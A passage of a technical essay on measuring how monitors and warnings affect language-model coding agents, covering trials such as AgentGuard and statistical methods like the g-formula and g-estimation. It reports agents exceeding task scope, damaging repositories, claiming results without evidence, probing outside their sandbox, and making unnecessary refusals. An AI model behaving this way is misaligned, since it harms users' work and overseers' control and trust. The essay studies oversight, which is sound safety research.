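Each run has two potential outcomes, one with the intervention and one without, so there are four types of run: safe either way, unsafe either way, rescued by the intervention, and harmed by it. A whole-run trial estimates the unsafe rate in each arm. Those two rates, and the fact that the four types' shares add up to one, give three equations for four unknown shares, so more data would not determine how the runs divide among the types.

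Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of users click under both the old and the new design. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. He derives the tightest limits the data allow. If $P_0$ is the unsafe rate without the intervention and $P_1$ the rate with it, then

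$$\max(0,\,P_0-P_1) \;\le\; \text{share rescued} \;\le\; \min(P_0,\,1-P_1),$$

$$\max(0,\,P_1-P_0) \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; \min(P_1,\,1-P_0).$$

In the constructed example, $P_0$ is 42% and $P_1$ is 28%, so always warning rescues between 14% and 42% of runs and harms between 0% and 28%. Grouping runs by features known at the start, such as the type of task, can narrow these ranges. Kallus proves that the ranges shrink to a single value only if, within every group, the outcome is certain in at least one arm, which will rarely be true for language model agents.

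Pairing runs by task doesn't get around this, because the pair consists of two separate runs and each has its own luck. (Deterministic branching, which holds that luck fixed, does make the split observable for the replayed run.)

Repetition can also show whether an intervention helps on some tasks more than others. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study whether a particular patient responds better to a particular drug. *Response heterogeneity* explains that this requires giving each patient each treatment more than once, which is often too slow, expensive or unethical. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, patients take four blood pressure drugs in turn and then repeat two of them, because a single round could not separate a drug's effect from normal day-to-day variation.

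Agents are easier to study in this respect because an experimenter can start every run from a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing carries over from one treatment to the next. Measuring the effect precisely still takes many runs. With ten runs per arm and a success rate near one half, the estimated effect on a single task has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

### AgentGuard and the judgement of reviewers

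Another way to get the split is to ask people to read the logs and decide what the intervention did. Dai and Wang (2026) tried both this and a whole-run comparison in *AGENTGUARD*. AgentGuard is a set of 15 written rules drawn from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, loads the relevant rules before it acts on each instruction. The rules serve as warnings and don't block anything.

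The researchers ran each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They counted a run as abnormal if, for example, the agent exceeded the task's scope, damaged the repository or reported results without evidence. Abnormal runs fell from 207 of 300 without the rules to 80 of 300 with them, a reduction of 42.3 percentage points (95% interval 33.0 to 51.7). Runs in which the agent handled everything correctly rose from 65 to 105.

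This effect is large, but the reviewers could see the rules in the logs and so knew which arm they were judging. Every task also had a planted problem, so the trade-off on ordinary tasks could be quite different.

Three reviewers then classified the effect of AgentGuard in each of the 300 guarded runs:

| Effect | Runs |
|---|---|
| Beneficial: safety gain, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Beneficial: safety gain, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
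| Neutral | 139 |
| Adverse: legitimate work lost | 25 |
| Adverse: safety loss | 6 |
| Adverse: both | 1 |

The reviewers agreed closely with each other, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the rules. They recorded a safety gain when AgentGuard prevented an abnormal action that occurred in the baseline. But each task had three baseline runs, and the action might have occurred in only one of them. By Kallus's limits, the two abnormal rates are compatible with anything from 127 to 207 rescued runs and from zero to 80 harmed ones. The reviewers counted 129 safety gains and seven safety losses, which are near the low end of both ranges, but the experiment can't confirm that the true numbers are that low.

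The classification also lists 55 runs as losing legitimate work, while the number of runs that completed all of it fell by only 21, from 147 to 126. Both figures can be right, because a rule may make a run skip one piece of work when it would have missed another anyway, and some guarded runs will have finished by luck where the baseline run did not. The completion rate fell by 7 percentage points, with an interval from a 17-point loss to a 3-point gain. Unnecessary refusals are firmer evidence that the intervention has a downside, since reviewers found them in 58 guarded runs and no baseline runs.

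### Random assignment in live use

Both of these experiments used prepared tasks. Arena (2026), a company that publishes rankings of AI models, randomises agents while people use them for their own work. Its method, introduced in June, independently assigns each session a random agent configuration. The effect of a component is the expected outcome when that component is fixed, minus the expected outcome under a baseline mixture, usually an equal mixture of the available options. The method estimates this effect by reweighting sessions using their known assignment probabilities, so it requires no assumption about why a user got a particular agent.

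In one week, people brought 160,480 tasks to the service. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered more than a million sessions and 69 models.

Arena's June rankings varied only the main model, so they are not evidence about oversight. Arena planned to add other components, such as system prompts and tools, and a monitor could be one of them. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes an index introduced in October that would be a suitable outcome measure because it covers unauthorised actions, among other things. The main obstacle may be that runs without oversight expose real users to harm. Comparing two monitors would avoid this, but would not show how much either improves on having no monitor.

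Random assignment also protects against bias only when the comparison includes every session. Arena measures steerability as the share of user corrections that the agent carries out successfully, so sessions without corrections don't count. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the corrections it does receive may come from harder tasks, which could lower its score regardless of how well it takes correction. A trial of warnings would have the same flaw if it measured only how agents behaved after a warning.

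### Which warning did the work

A whole-run comparison gives one number for the entire setup. In the constructed example, always warning lowers the unsafe rate by 14 points, but the trial does not show that ten of those points come from the second warning and four from the first. We could separate the two effects by adding arms that warn only once. The expected unsafe rates would be 42% with no warnings, 38% with only the first, 32% with only the second and 28% with both. But a run with ten decision points has 1,024 possible warning schedules, not counting rules that make a warning depend on what the agent does.

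Vasudev and colleagues used paired runs to identify which interventions did the damage. Every disruption came from a question that the baseline agent had answered correctly within its first two steps, so they advise against intervening that early. However, the outcomes in these pairs can also differ by chance, which makes the attribution less reliable. They also tested timing directly, with an arm that allowed interventions only after step five. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 53% of the time in that arm, compared with 51% when the critic could intervene at any step and 57% without the critic. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 4.3% with late-only rollback, compared with 6.9% with rollback at any step and 5.8% at baseline. Waiting may have reduced the harm on HotPotQA and removed the benefit on ALFWorld, though all of these differences are small.

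AgentGuard has the same limitation because it applied all 15 rules together. Dai and Wang break the effects down by type of rule, but they use the reviewers' judgements rather than separate experimental arms.

Smaller effects also take much larger trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point effect of both warnings at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 180 runs per arm. Detecting the four-point effect of the first warning alone would take about 2,350 runs per arm. If a monitor halved unsafe endings from 1% to 0.5%, detecting even the effect of the whole setup would take about 4,700 runs per arm.

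## The case for analysing recorded runs: the g-formula and inverse probability weighting

A company whose agents work for customers every day may already have logged more runs than it could afford to generate in a trial. Reusing those runs takes no extra model time, and nobody has to switch off a monitor to create a control group. The logs cover ordinary work, including rare failures that test tasks might never produce. An analyst can also use the same logs to compare many intervention rules, including some that no overseer has followed.

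In return, the analyst must make assumptions about how the overseer decided when to step in. If these assumptions hold, Robins's g-methods recover the effect of an intervention rule from logs in which both usual comparisons fail.

### A cohort of agents

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, argue that controlled tests alone cannot establish how agents behave in ordinary work. They compare the problem to studying smoking. Researchers could not assign people to smoke, so studies such as the Nurses' Health Study followed large groups for years and recorded who smoked and who later fell ill. An experimenter can order an agent to be curious, but they write that an agent that complies "demonstrates its obedience, not necessarily its curiosity".

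They treat each agent as a member of a cohort, its language model as its genetic makeup, and the number of tasks it has completed as its age. They enrolled 200 agents, which ran on nine models, and gave each the same 18 tasks in the same order, for 3,600 tasks in all. The instructions named the files each task needed. An agent counted as curious if it opened any other file in the task folder. It counted as probing if it went further, for example by searching outside the folder, inspecting the machine or using private information it had found.

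Agents were curious in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. The analysis adjusted for the model, the task and the number of commands so far. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55) when an agent had been curious earlier in the task as when it had not. Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of probing events (5% to 38%).

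The interval for the odds ratio only just excludes 1, and the causal interpretation has problems. All the probing came from 72 agents, which each probed in about nine of their 18 tasks. The analysis adjusts for differences between models, which may explain this, but not for lasting differences between agents that share a model. Curiosity also fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the rest. If curiosity caused a quarter of all probing, we would expect probing to fall by two or three percentage points. Probing stayed between 17% and 19%, although a change that small would be hard to detect with this much data.

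This cohort shows how to set up such a study, but its exposure is the agent's own behaviour, not an oversight intervention. The agents worked in a sandbox on assigned tasks, and Jiang and Colditz say the findings don't show how deployed agents behave.

They also adjust by ordinary regression, which would fail if earlier curiosity affected later curiosity through something that also leads to probing. Each agent kept a notebook from one task to the next. Suppose an agent opens an unneeded file and notes down a directory that the file mentions. The note could lead it to open more files in the next task and to look at the directory. The notebook then plays the same role as the credentials file in the constructed example, and ordinary regression fails whether or not it adjusts for the notebook. This matters less for their main estimate, which concerns curiosity within a single task, than it would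 for an estimate of the effect of curiosity across all of an agent's tasks.

### Four assumptions

The consistency assumption is that if a run received the interventions that a rule requires, its recorded outcome is its potential outcome under that rule. This only makes sense if the intervention is well defined. "Preventing curiosity" could mean locking the files, rewriting the instructions or training a different model, and each might change probing by a different amount. Warnings are easier to define because the log usually contains their exact text. But if the monitor's wording changed halfway through the year, an analyst who pools the two versions estimates the effect of a mixture of the two.

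Sequential exchangeability requires that, given the recorded history, the choice to intervene is independent of the run's potential outcomes:

$$Y(\pi) \perp A_t \mid H_t \quad \text{at every decision point } t.$$

The log doesn't have to contain everything that affects the outcome. In the constructed data, the agent's misreading of the task is missing from the record, but the condition still holds because the monitor reacts only to whether the agent opened the credentials file. The condition is harder to defend in medicine. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who act on impressions of a patient's frailty that they never write down. As in the zidovudine study, no analysis of the data can establish that the condition holds. It may be easier to defend for an automated monitor than for a doctor, since a company can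 log everything the monitor receives as input.

Overlap means that every choice the rule requires had some chance of happening:

$$P(A_t = \pi(h) \mid H_t = h) > 0 \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that the rule can lead to.}$$

Feng and colleagues mention hospitals where a creatinine level above 3.0 always leads to dialysis. Their records include no untreated patients above that level, so they can't show what would happen to such patients without dialysis. A monitor that always warns above a fixed risk score creates the same gap. The constructed monitor avoids it because it always has some chance of warning and some chance of not warning.

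The last assumption is no interference, which means that one run's outcome does not depend on interventions in other runs. *Causal Inference* illustrates a violation with a patient named Zeus, who dies after his heart transplant because he is so upset that Hera also received one. Agents can interfere with each other through a shared repository, a shared memory file or a queue for human approval. For example, a warning that stops one agent from changing a shared password also affects the next agent that needs the password. One solution is to treat all the runs that share something as a single run, but this leaves far fewer independent observations.

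### The g-formula for two decision points

Robins published the g-formula in 1986. The "g" stands for generalised treatment regimes, which include rules that respond to earlier events. For two decision points, we can derive the formula in four steps. We want to find the average outcome if every run received the choices $a_1$ and $a_2$.

By exchangeability at the first decision point, runs that received $a_1$ are representative of all runs:

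$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = E[Y(a_1,a_2) \mid A_1 = a_1].$$

We then split these runs by whether the agent opened the file, and weight each group by its share:

$$= \sum_l E[Y(a_1,a_2) \mid A_1 = a_1, L = l]\; P(L = l \mid A_1 = a_1).$$

By exchangeability at the second decision point, the runs within each group that received $a_2$ are representative of the group. Overlap guarantees that there are some:

$$= \sum_l E[Y(a_1,a_2) \mid A_1 = a_1, L = l, A_2 = a_2]\; P(L = l \mid A_1 = a_1).$$

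By consistency, the potential outcome of these runs is the outcome in the log:

$$= \sum_l E[Y \mid A_1 = a_1, L = l, A_2 = a_2]\; P(L = l \mid A_1 = a_1).$$

Every term in the last line is a share that we can read from the table of constructed data. Among runs with a first warning, 40% of agents opened the file. With both warnings, 50% of runs in which the agent opened the file were unsafe, and 13.3% of the others. With no first warning, 60% opened the file, and with no warning at all the unsafe shares were 56.7% and 20%. Therefore

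$$\text{always warn: } 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.133 = 0.28,$$

$$\text{never warn: } 0.6 \times 0.567 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.42.$$

The difference is −14 percentage points, which is the true effect.

These are the same four unsafe shares that gave −6.7 points when we compared runs with file opening held fixed. The g-formula weights them by how often agents open the file under each rule, 40% with the first warning and 60% without it, so the estimate includes the first warning's effect of keeping agents away from the file.

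The averaging also removes the collider bias, even if the analyst doesn't know that some agents misread the task. After a first warning, 75% of the agents that opened the file had misread the task, compared with 33% of those that didn't. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the runs gives $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.33 = 0.5$, which is the correct share of agents that misread the task. The same calculation for runs without a first warning gives $0.6 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$.

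We can use the same method to evaluate a rule that reacts to the agent. Suppose the monitor always gives the first warning but repeats it only if the agent opens the file. The unsafe share would be $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.233 = 0.34$. This rule achieves eight of the 14 points and gives an average of 1.4 warnings per run instead of two, which a team might prefer if warnings annoy users or slow the agent down.

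### Longer runs

With $T$ decision points, the same argument applies at each one in turn. Write $h_0 = x$ for the task, and let the rule determine each intervention, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The g-formula is then

$$E[Y(\pi)] = \sum_{h_T} E[Y \mid H_T = h_T, A_T = \pi(h_T)]\; P(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(l_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where the sum covers every history that can arise under the rule, and at $t = 1$ the only thing to condition on is the task. Runs that stop early fit into this if we carry their final state forward to $T$. The probabilities of the overseer's own choices don't appear anywhere in the product, because the rule has replaced them.

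The number of possible histories grows too fast to sum over them all directly, so analysts usually simulate. They fit one model that predicts the next features from the history and another that predicts the outcome. They generate many artificial runs, applying the rule at every decision point, and average the predicted outcomes. To get a confidence interval, they repeat the whole procedure on resampled data.

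A rule can also specify how often the overseer checks the agent. Neugebauer, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of the Joint Effect of a Dynamic Treatment Intervention*, study this in diabetes care, where doctors adjust treatment according to blood tests. They note that two perfect trials of the same treatment rule could validly reach different conclusions if doctors tested patients' blood at different intervals, so they treat testing as a second intervention. For agents, a rule such as "warn when the proposed command touches credentials" will have a different effect if the monitor reads every command than if it reads one in ten. Neugebauer and colleagues also show that the overlap requirement is weaker if a test affects the patient only through the treatment that follows, which is a reasonable assumption for a monitor that reads silently.

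The simulated version can show an effect even when warnings have no effect on any run. In that case, because opening the file is a collider, the unsafe share within each group will generally still depend on the first warning, and the frequency of opening the file may too. These two dependences cancel exactly in the true g-formula. But Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that standard models, such as logistic regressions, generally can't both be correct and cancel. With a large enough log, the analyst is then certain to find an effect of a useless warning. Robins called this the null paradox, and it led him to look for methods that don't require modelling how the features evolve.

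### Inverse probability weighting

The g-formula models how the agent behaves, while inverse probability weighting models how the overseer behaves. To get from one to the other, we multiply and divide each term of the two-step formula by the probability of the overseer's choices, $P(a_1)P(a_2 \mid a_1, l)$. The sum becomes an average over the recorded runs:

$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1 = a_1, A_2 = a_2\}\; Y}{P(A_1 = a_1)\; P(A_2 = a_2 \mid A_1 = a_1, L)}\right].$$

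The numerator keeps only runs that followed the rule. The denominator is the probability that a run with the same history would follow it. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes each weight as the number of copies of a run. A run that had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the choices it did counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar runs that received different choices.

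We know the monitor's probabilities in the constructed data, so the whole calculation is a matter of counting:

| Rule | File opened | Runs | Probability of these choices | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | Yes | 1,600 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 4,000 | 800 × 2.5 = 2,000 |
| Always warn | No | 600 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 6,000 | 80 × 10 = 800 |
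| Never warn | Yes | 600 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 6,000 | 340 × 10 = 3,400 |
| Never warn | No | 1,600 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 4,000 | 320 × 2.5 = 800 |

Each rule now has 10,000 weighted runs, as if the monitor had applied it to every run in the log. Always warning gives 2,800 unsafe runs and never warning gives 4,200, so the estimates are again 28% and 42%.

The g-formula and weighting agree exactly here because we used the full table without simplifying it. Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, show the same agreement in a hypothetical study of HIV treatment with a million patients. All three g-methods give an effect of 50.0 on the final cell count, whereas ordinary regression gives 60.9 without adjustment for viral load and 42.6 with it.

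The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. We calculate that the standard error of the −14-point estimate is about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for a trial that randomly assigned 10,000 runs to the two rules. The log therefore gives about as much precision as a trial of 3,300 runs, which makes it well worth analysing if it already exists.

Large weights are the main practical problem, because a few unusual runs can dominate the result. The usual fix is to cap the weights at a high percentile and report the results with and without the cap. UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* also covers this approach. Capping is risky because the runs with large weights are the ones in which the monitor did something unusual, and they contain most of the information about what would have happened otherwise. If we cap the constructed weights at 5 instead of 10 and divide by the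 total weight, the unsafe shares become 34.3% and 35.7%, and the estimated effect shrinks from −14 points to −1.4. This cap affects more than a quarter of the runs used, far more than an analyst would normally allow.

### Stabilised weights and marginal structural models

Stabilised weights replace the 1 on top of each fraction with the probability of the overseer's choice given only its earlier choices:

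$$SW = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(A_t \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1})}{P(A_t \mid H_t)}.$$

If the overseer ignored the agent's behaviour, the two probabilities would be equal and every weight would be 1. In the constructed data, 44% of runs with a first warning also get a second. The stabilised weights for runs with two warnings are therefore $0.44/0.8 = 0.55$ when the agent opened the file and $0.44/0.2 = 2.2$ when it didn't. The weighted data now contain 2,200 runs instead of 10,000. Of these 2,200 runs, 616 are unsafe, so the unsafe share is still 28%.

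The larger weight is still four times the smaller one, so stabilising gains nothing in this comparison. It helps when few runs follow any particular rule exactly and the analyst has to borrow information across rules. If a monitor warns with probability one half at each of ten decision points, only about ten runs in 10,000 will receive a warning every time. A marginal structural model gets around this by describing the average potential outcome with a simple equation, such as

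$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \beta_2 a_2.$$

The model is called marginal because it averages over the agents' behaviour, and structural because it describes potential outcomes. We estimate it by regressing the outcome on the warnings, using the weights. The regression leaves out the file because the weights already account for it. In the constructed data this gives $\beta_0 = 0.42$, $\beta_1 = -0.04$ and $\beta_2 = -0.10$, which also shows how much each warning contributes.

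For long runs, even this has too many terms, so analysts often let the risk depend only on the number of warnings. In our example, this shortcut gives −7 points per warning. The total of −14 is still right, but the model overstates the first warning's effect by almost a factor of two and understates the second's. A team that could give only one warning could not tell from this model that the second is more effective.

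Robins and colleagues also warn that these models cannot show whether an intervention works better in some circumstances that arise during follow-up. To find out whether a warning helps more once the agent has opened the file, for example, one would use g-estimation, another of Robins's methods.

### Doubly robust estimation

The g-formula fails if the model of the agent is wrong, and weighting fails if the model of the overseer is wrong. Doubly robust estimators use both models and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct. For two decision points, let $Q_2(L)$ be the predicted risk for runs with choices $a_1$ and $a_2$ and feature $L$, and let $Q_1$ be the average of $Q_2(L)$ among runs that received $a_1$. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities of the two choices. The estimate is the average, over all runs, of

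$$Q_1 + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1 = a_1\}}{p_1}\bigl(Q_2(L) - Q_1\bigr) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1 = a_1, A_2 = a_2\}}{p_1 p_2}\bigl(Y - Q_2(L)\bigr).$$

It starts from the predicted risk and then adds weighted corrections for the prediction errors at each stage.

For example, suppose an analyst of the constructed data uses an outcome model that wrongly predicts a 35% risk for every run. The middle term is zero. In the last term, 2,800 of the weighted runs that always received warnings are unsafe, but the model predicts 3,500. The correction is therefore −7 points, which brings the estimate to the true value of 28%. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right, but the analyst wrongly believes the second warning was given with probability 50% and gives every run that always received warnings a weight of 4. The prediction errors average zero within each group, so they also average zero after weighting,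 and the estimate is still 28%. If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimate is 39.4%, close to the naive 40%.

Neugebauer and colleagues list two estimators of this kind for treatments that vary over time: augmented inverse probability weighting and targeted minimum loss-based estimation. Neither helps if the log omits something the overseer reacted to, because then both of the models that each estimator uses are wrong.

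### When the history is text

The constructed example compresses everything an agent does into one yes-or-no feature. In a real log, the history at a decision point may be thousands of words of commands, file contents and error messages, and no two histories will be identical. The analyst can't calculate shares from a table and has to model them. The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | What the analyst has to model | What this involves for agent logs |
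|---|---|---|
| Simulated g-formula | How the run continues after each choice, and how it ends | Predicting the agent's next action and the reply from its tools, many times in succession |
| Inverse probability weighting | How likely the overseer was to intervene at each history | Reading the probability from the monitor's own records, or predicting a person's decisions from the text |
| Doubly robust estimation | The overseer's choices, and the expected outcome at each stage | Both a model of the overseer and a series of risk predictions from partial runs |

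Simulation is the most demanding, since small errors at each step accumulate over a long run. *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula* (2026) replaces the usual regressions with a neural network designed for sequences. The analyst can also avoid simulating text by working backwards from the last decision point. The analyst predicts the outcome from the history at that point, sets the last intervention to what the rule requires, and uses the resulting prediction as the outcome to predict from the decision point before. Repeating this back to the start gives the same quantity as the g-formula. These backward predictions can also supply the $Q$ terms in a doubly robust estimator. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies sequence networks to doubly robust estimation with long histories.

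Weighting looks more attractive for automated monitors than for human overseers. If a monitor intervenes at random with a recorded probability, the analyst doesn't need a model of the overseer, and the agent's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. With human overseers, the analyst has to predict from the text when a person would have stepped in, and a summary of the text that omits what caught the person's attention will reintroduce confounding.

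More flexible models don't remove this problem. Richardson and Rotnitzky write that some of Robins's later research came from a concern that even doubly robust methods might not control confounding adequately when the confounders are continuous and high-dimensional. Text is an extreme case of such a confounder.

### Off-policy evaluation

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. They estimate how well a new policy (the target policy) would perform, using data generated by another policy (the logging policy). For oversight, the logging policy is whatever the overseer did, and the target policy is the intervention rule $\pi$.

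Most of the estimators in one field have a counterpart in the other. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded outcome by the product of the ratios $\pi(A_t \mid H_t)/P(A_t \mid H_t)$, which is inverse probability weighting extended to rules that involve chance. Fitted Q evaluation is a form of the backward prediction described above, and doubly robust estimators have the same name in both fields. Richardson and Rotnitzky recount that Robins reinvented dynamic programming, a foundation of reinforcement learning, in 1989 without knowing of Richard Bellman's earlier work. Robins thought it would be of only theoretical interest for finding the best treatment rules from epidemiological data.

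Off-policy evaluation has also shown clearly that weighting can greatly reduce the effective amount of data. The standard effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. In the constructed data, the 2,200 runs that always received warnings have an effective sample size of about 1,430. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of just 1.9 from 500 recorded patient trajectories for a language model that recommends sepsis treatment. One trajectory carried two thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped nearly half of the individual ratios. A policy fitted to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of only 2.46.

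An overseer's rule should usually do better than this, because the overseer makes only a few yes-or-no choices per run. The result also depends on how far the new rule departs from the old one. For example, suppose the new rule gives the first warning and repeats it only if the agent opens the file. The constructed monitor already tends to behave this way, so 4,000 runs follow the rule, all with a weight of 2.5, and the effective sample size is the full 4,000. Logs are therefore better for evaluating adjustments to an existing monitor than for evaluating a completely different one. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the choice of logging policy can greatly affect accuracy, and that choosing actions uniformly at random isn't always best. A team that expects to compare particular rules later can plan its logging with those rules in mind.

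Existing work on language-model agents mostly evaluates the agent, not its overseer. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, compares ways to use logged runs to estimate how different agent policies would score. There, the action is the text the agent writes, so there are far more possible actions than "warn" and "don't warn", and the ratios come from the likelihood of the text's tokens.

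*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Off-policy evaluation normally assumes that nobody can run the target policy, but with language models, generating text is cheap and expert grading is expensive. A team that can recreate its tasks could therefore run the new intervention rule and grade the results. Logs are most valuable when the tasks can't be recreated, for instance because they involved a real customer or a server whose state nobody saved.

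As of early December 2026, no published study seems to apply the g-formula, inverse probability weighting or doubly robust estimation to logs of warnings or restrictions given to language-model agents. Sawarni and colleagues study such interventions, but they randomised them. The nearest analysis of ordinary logs is *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which evaluates rules for choosing a health coach's tools and conversational style. It uses weighting and an augmented version that also corrects for users who leave no rating. Very few weights were extreme, with at most 0.29% reaching a cap of 50. But the analysis treats each turn as a separate decision, and the paper does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value, which a team would need to choose between two intervention rules.

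## Estimating one intervention at a time: structural nested models and g-estimation

An overseer in the middle of a run faces a narrower decision than a company choosing between two monitors. Once the agent has opened the credentials file, nobody can change the earlier steps, and the overseer has to decide whether to interrupt now. Knowing the value of a whole rule isn't enough to decide this, because a rule that works well on average may still include warnings that achieve nothing. Interruptions also take time, and a reviewer who can check only two actions in a run of thirty needs to know where a check would help most.

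Marginal structural models can't show whether a warning helps more after some histories than after others. For that we need the blip $b(h;\pi)$, the average effect of intervening once after history $h$ when rule $\pi$ governs everything afterwards. A structural nested mean model is a set of equations for the blips, one for each decision point. The usual form is

$$b_t(h;\pi) = \psi_t^{\top} f_t(h),$$

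where $f_t(h)$ is a list of features that might change the effect and $\psi_t$ is a list of coefficients to estimate. The simplest version has a single coefficient per decision point, so the effect is the same after every history. The equations contain nothing about what makes a run dangerous in the first place.

Robins introduced these models in 1994, in a paper on trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, argue that the models have considerable advantages over the alternatives and regret that applied researchers have seldom used them.

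### Working backwards through the constructed data

G-estimation, the method for fitting these models, starts with the intervention at the last decision point, because no later intervention can complicate its effect. In the constructed data, we group runs by whether they received the first warning and whether the agent opened the file, then compare runs with and without the second warning within each group. The share of unsafe runs is 10 percentage points lower with the second warning in all four groups, so its blip is −0.10 in each.

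We next remove this effect from the data by adding 0.10 to the outcome of each run that received the second warning. Among these runs, a safe one now counts as 0.1 and an unsafe one as 1.1. No single run could have such an outcome, but the average is the unsafe share we would expect if the monitor had never given the second warning.

| First warning | Runs | Unsafe | Second warnings | Adjusted total | Adjusted share |
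|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5,000 | 1,820 | 2,800 | 1,820 + 280 = 2,100 | 42% |
| Yes | 5,000 | 1,680 | 2,200 | 1,680 + 220 = 1,900 | 38% |

The first warning's blip is $0.38 - 0.42 = -0.04$. The two blips add up to $-0.14$, the true effect of always warning rather than never warning.

This works because we hold the credentials file fixed when estimating the second warning's blip but let it vary when estimating the first's. Ordinary regression has to either hold it fixed for both warnings or let it vary for both.

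Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, call the procedure peeling. With ten decision points, the analyst estimates the tenth blip, removes it from the outcomes, estimates the ninth from the adjusted outcomes, and continues back to the first.

### How the continuation changes the answer

The −0.04 is the first warning's effect if no second warning ever follows. Other continuations give other answers:

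| What the monitor does at the second decision point | Unsafe with first warning | Unsafe without it | Blip of first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 38.0% | 42.0% | −4.0 points |
| Follows the logged rule | 33.6% | 36.4% | −2.8 points |
| Warns only if the agent opened the file | 34.0% | 36.0% | −2.0 points |
| Always warns | 28.0% | 32.0% | −4.0 points |

The logged rule reduces the first warning's effect because agents that stay away from the file get fewer second warnings. The reduction is larger if the monitor warns only when the agent has opened the file, since the first warning then lowers the share of runs with a second one from 60% to 40%. At 10 points per second warning, this removes 2 points, or half of the first warning's effect. "Always warns" and "never warns" give the same answer only because, under either rule, the first warning doesn't affect whether a second one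 follows, and because the second is equally effective in every group.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A team deciding whether to add an early warning to its current monitor should use the −2.8, since that monitor will keep running. The −4.0 is more useful for comparing warnings across companies, because it doesn't depend on how any one monitor is set up, but it is harder to estimate. For the logged continuation, we only have to compare the recorded outcomes of runs with the same history. For any other continuation, we have to adjust for the later interventions, which requires a model of their effects.

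### The estimating equation

Real histories are too varied to sort into four groups, so the analyst needs an equation that works without exact matches. Let $e(h)$ be the probability that the overseer intervenes after history $h$. The first step is to adjust the outcome for the difference between what the overseer did later and what the continuation requires:

$$\tilde{Y}_t = Y + \sum_{j>t} \{\pi(H_j) - A_j\}\, b_j(H_j;\pi).$$

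If the continuation is never to intervene, $\pi(H_j)$ is zero and the sum takes away the blip of every later intervention. Taking away −0.10 is the same as adding 0.10, as we did above. The coefficients then solve

$$\sum_{\text{runs}} \{A_t - e(H_t)\}\, f_t(H_t)\, \bigl[\tilde{Y}_t - A_t\, b_t(H_t;\pi) - q(H_t)\bigr] = 0,$$

where $q(h)$ is a prediction of the adjusted outcome without an intervention at $t$. In words, once we have removed the effects of the current and later interventions, the remaining outcome should have no association with whether the overseer intervened, among runs with the same history. If an association remains, the coefficients are wrong.

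We can try this on the second warning, with a constant effect and no outcome prediction at all ($q = 0$). After the agent opens the file, the monitor warns with probability 0.8, so $A_2 - e$ is 0.2 for runs with the warning and −0.8 for runs without it. If the agent left the file alone, the values are 0.8 and −0.2. Multiplying the unsafe runs in each group by these values gives

$$\psi_2 = \frac{0.2(1{,}920) - 0.8(580) + 0.8(120) - 0.2(880)}{0.2(4{,}000) + 0.8(1{,}000)} = \frac{-160}{1{,}600} = -0.10.$$

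The denominator applies the same multipliers to the number of runs with the warning. By contrast, a plain comparison of these runs made the second warning look harmful by 11.6 points.

Subtracting the known probability from the treatment is called centring, and it protects the estimate from errors in the outcome model. Among runs with the same history, $A_t - e(H_t)$ averages zero. For example, of the 5,000 runs in which the agent opened the file, 4,000 had the warning and 1,000 did not, and $4{,}000 \times 0.2 - 1{,}000 \times 0.8 = 0$. Any prediction that depends only on the history is multiplied by this difference, so its contribution also averages zero. An analyst could predict a 90% risk for all 5,000 runs and still estimate an effect of −0.10.

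A good prediction reduces noise. We calculate that using the correct risk for each group lowers the standard error of the second blip from about 1.5 points to 1.1, about the same reduction as doubling the number of runs would give.

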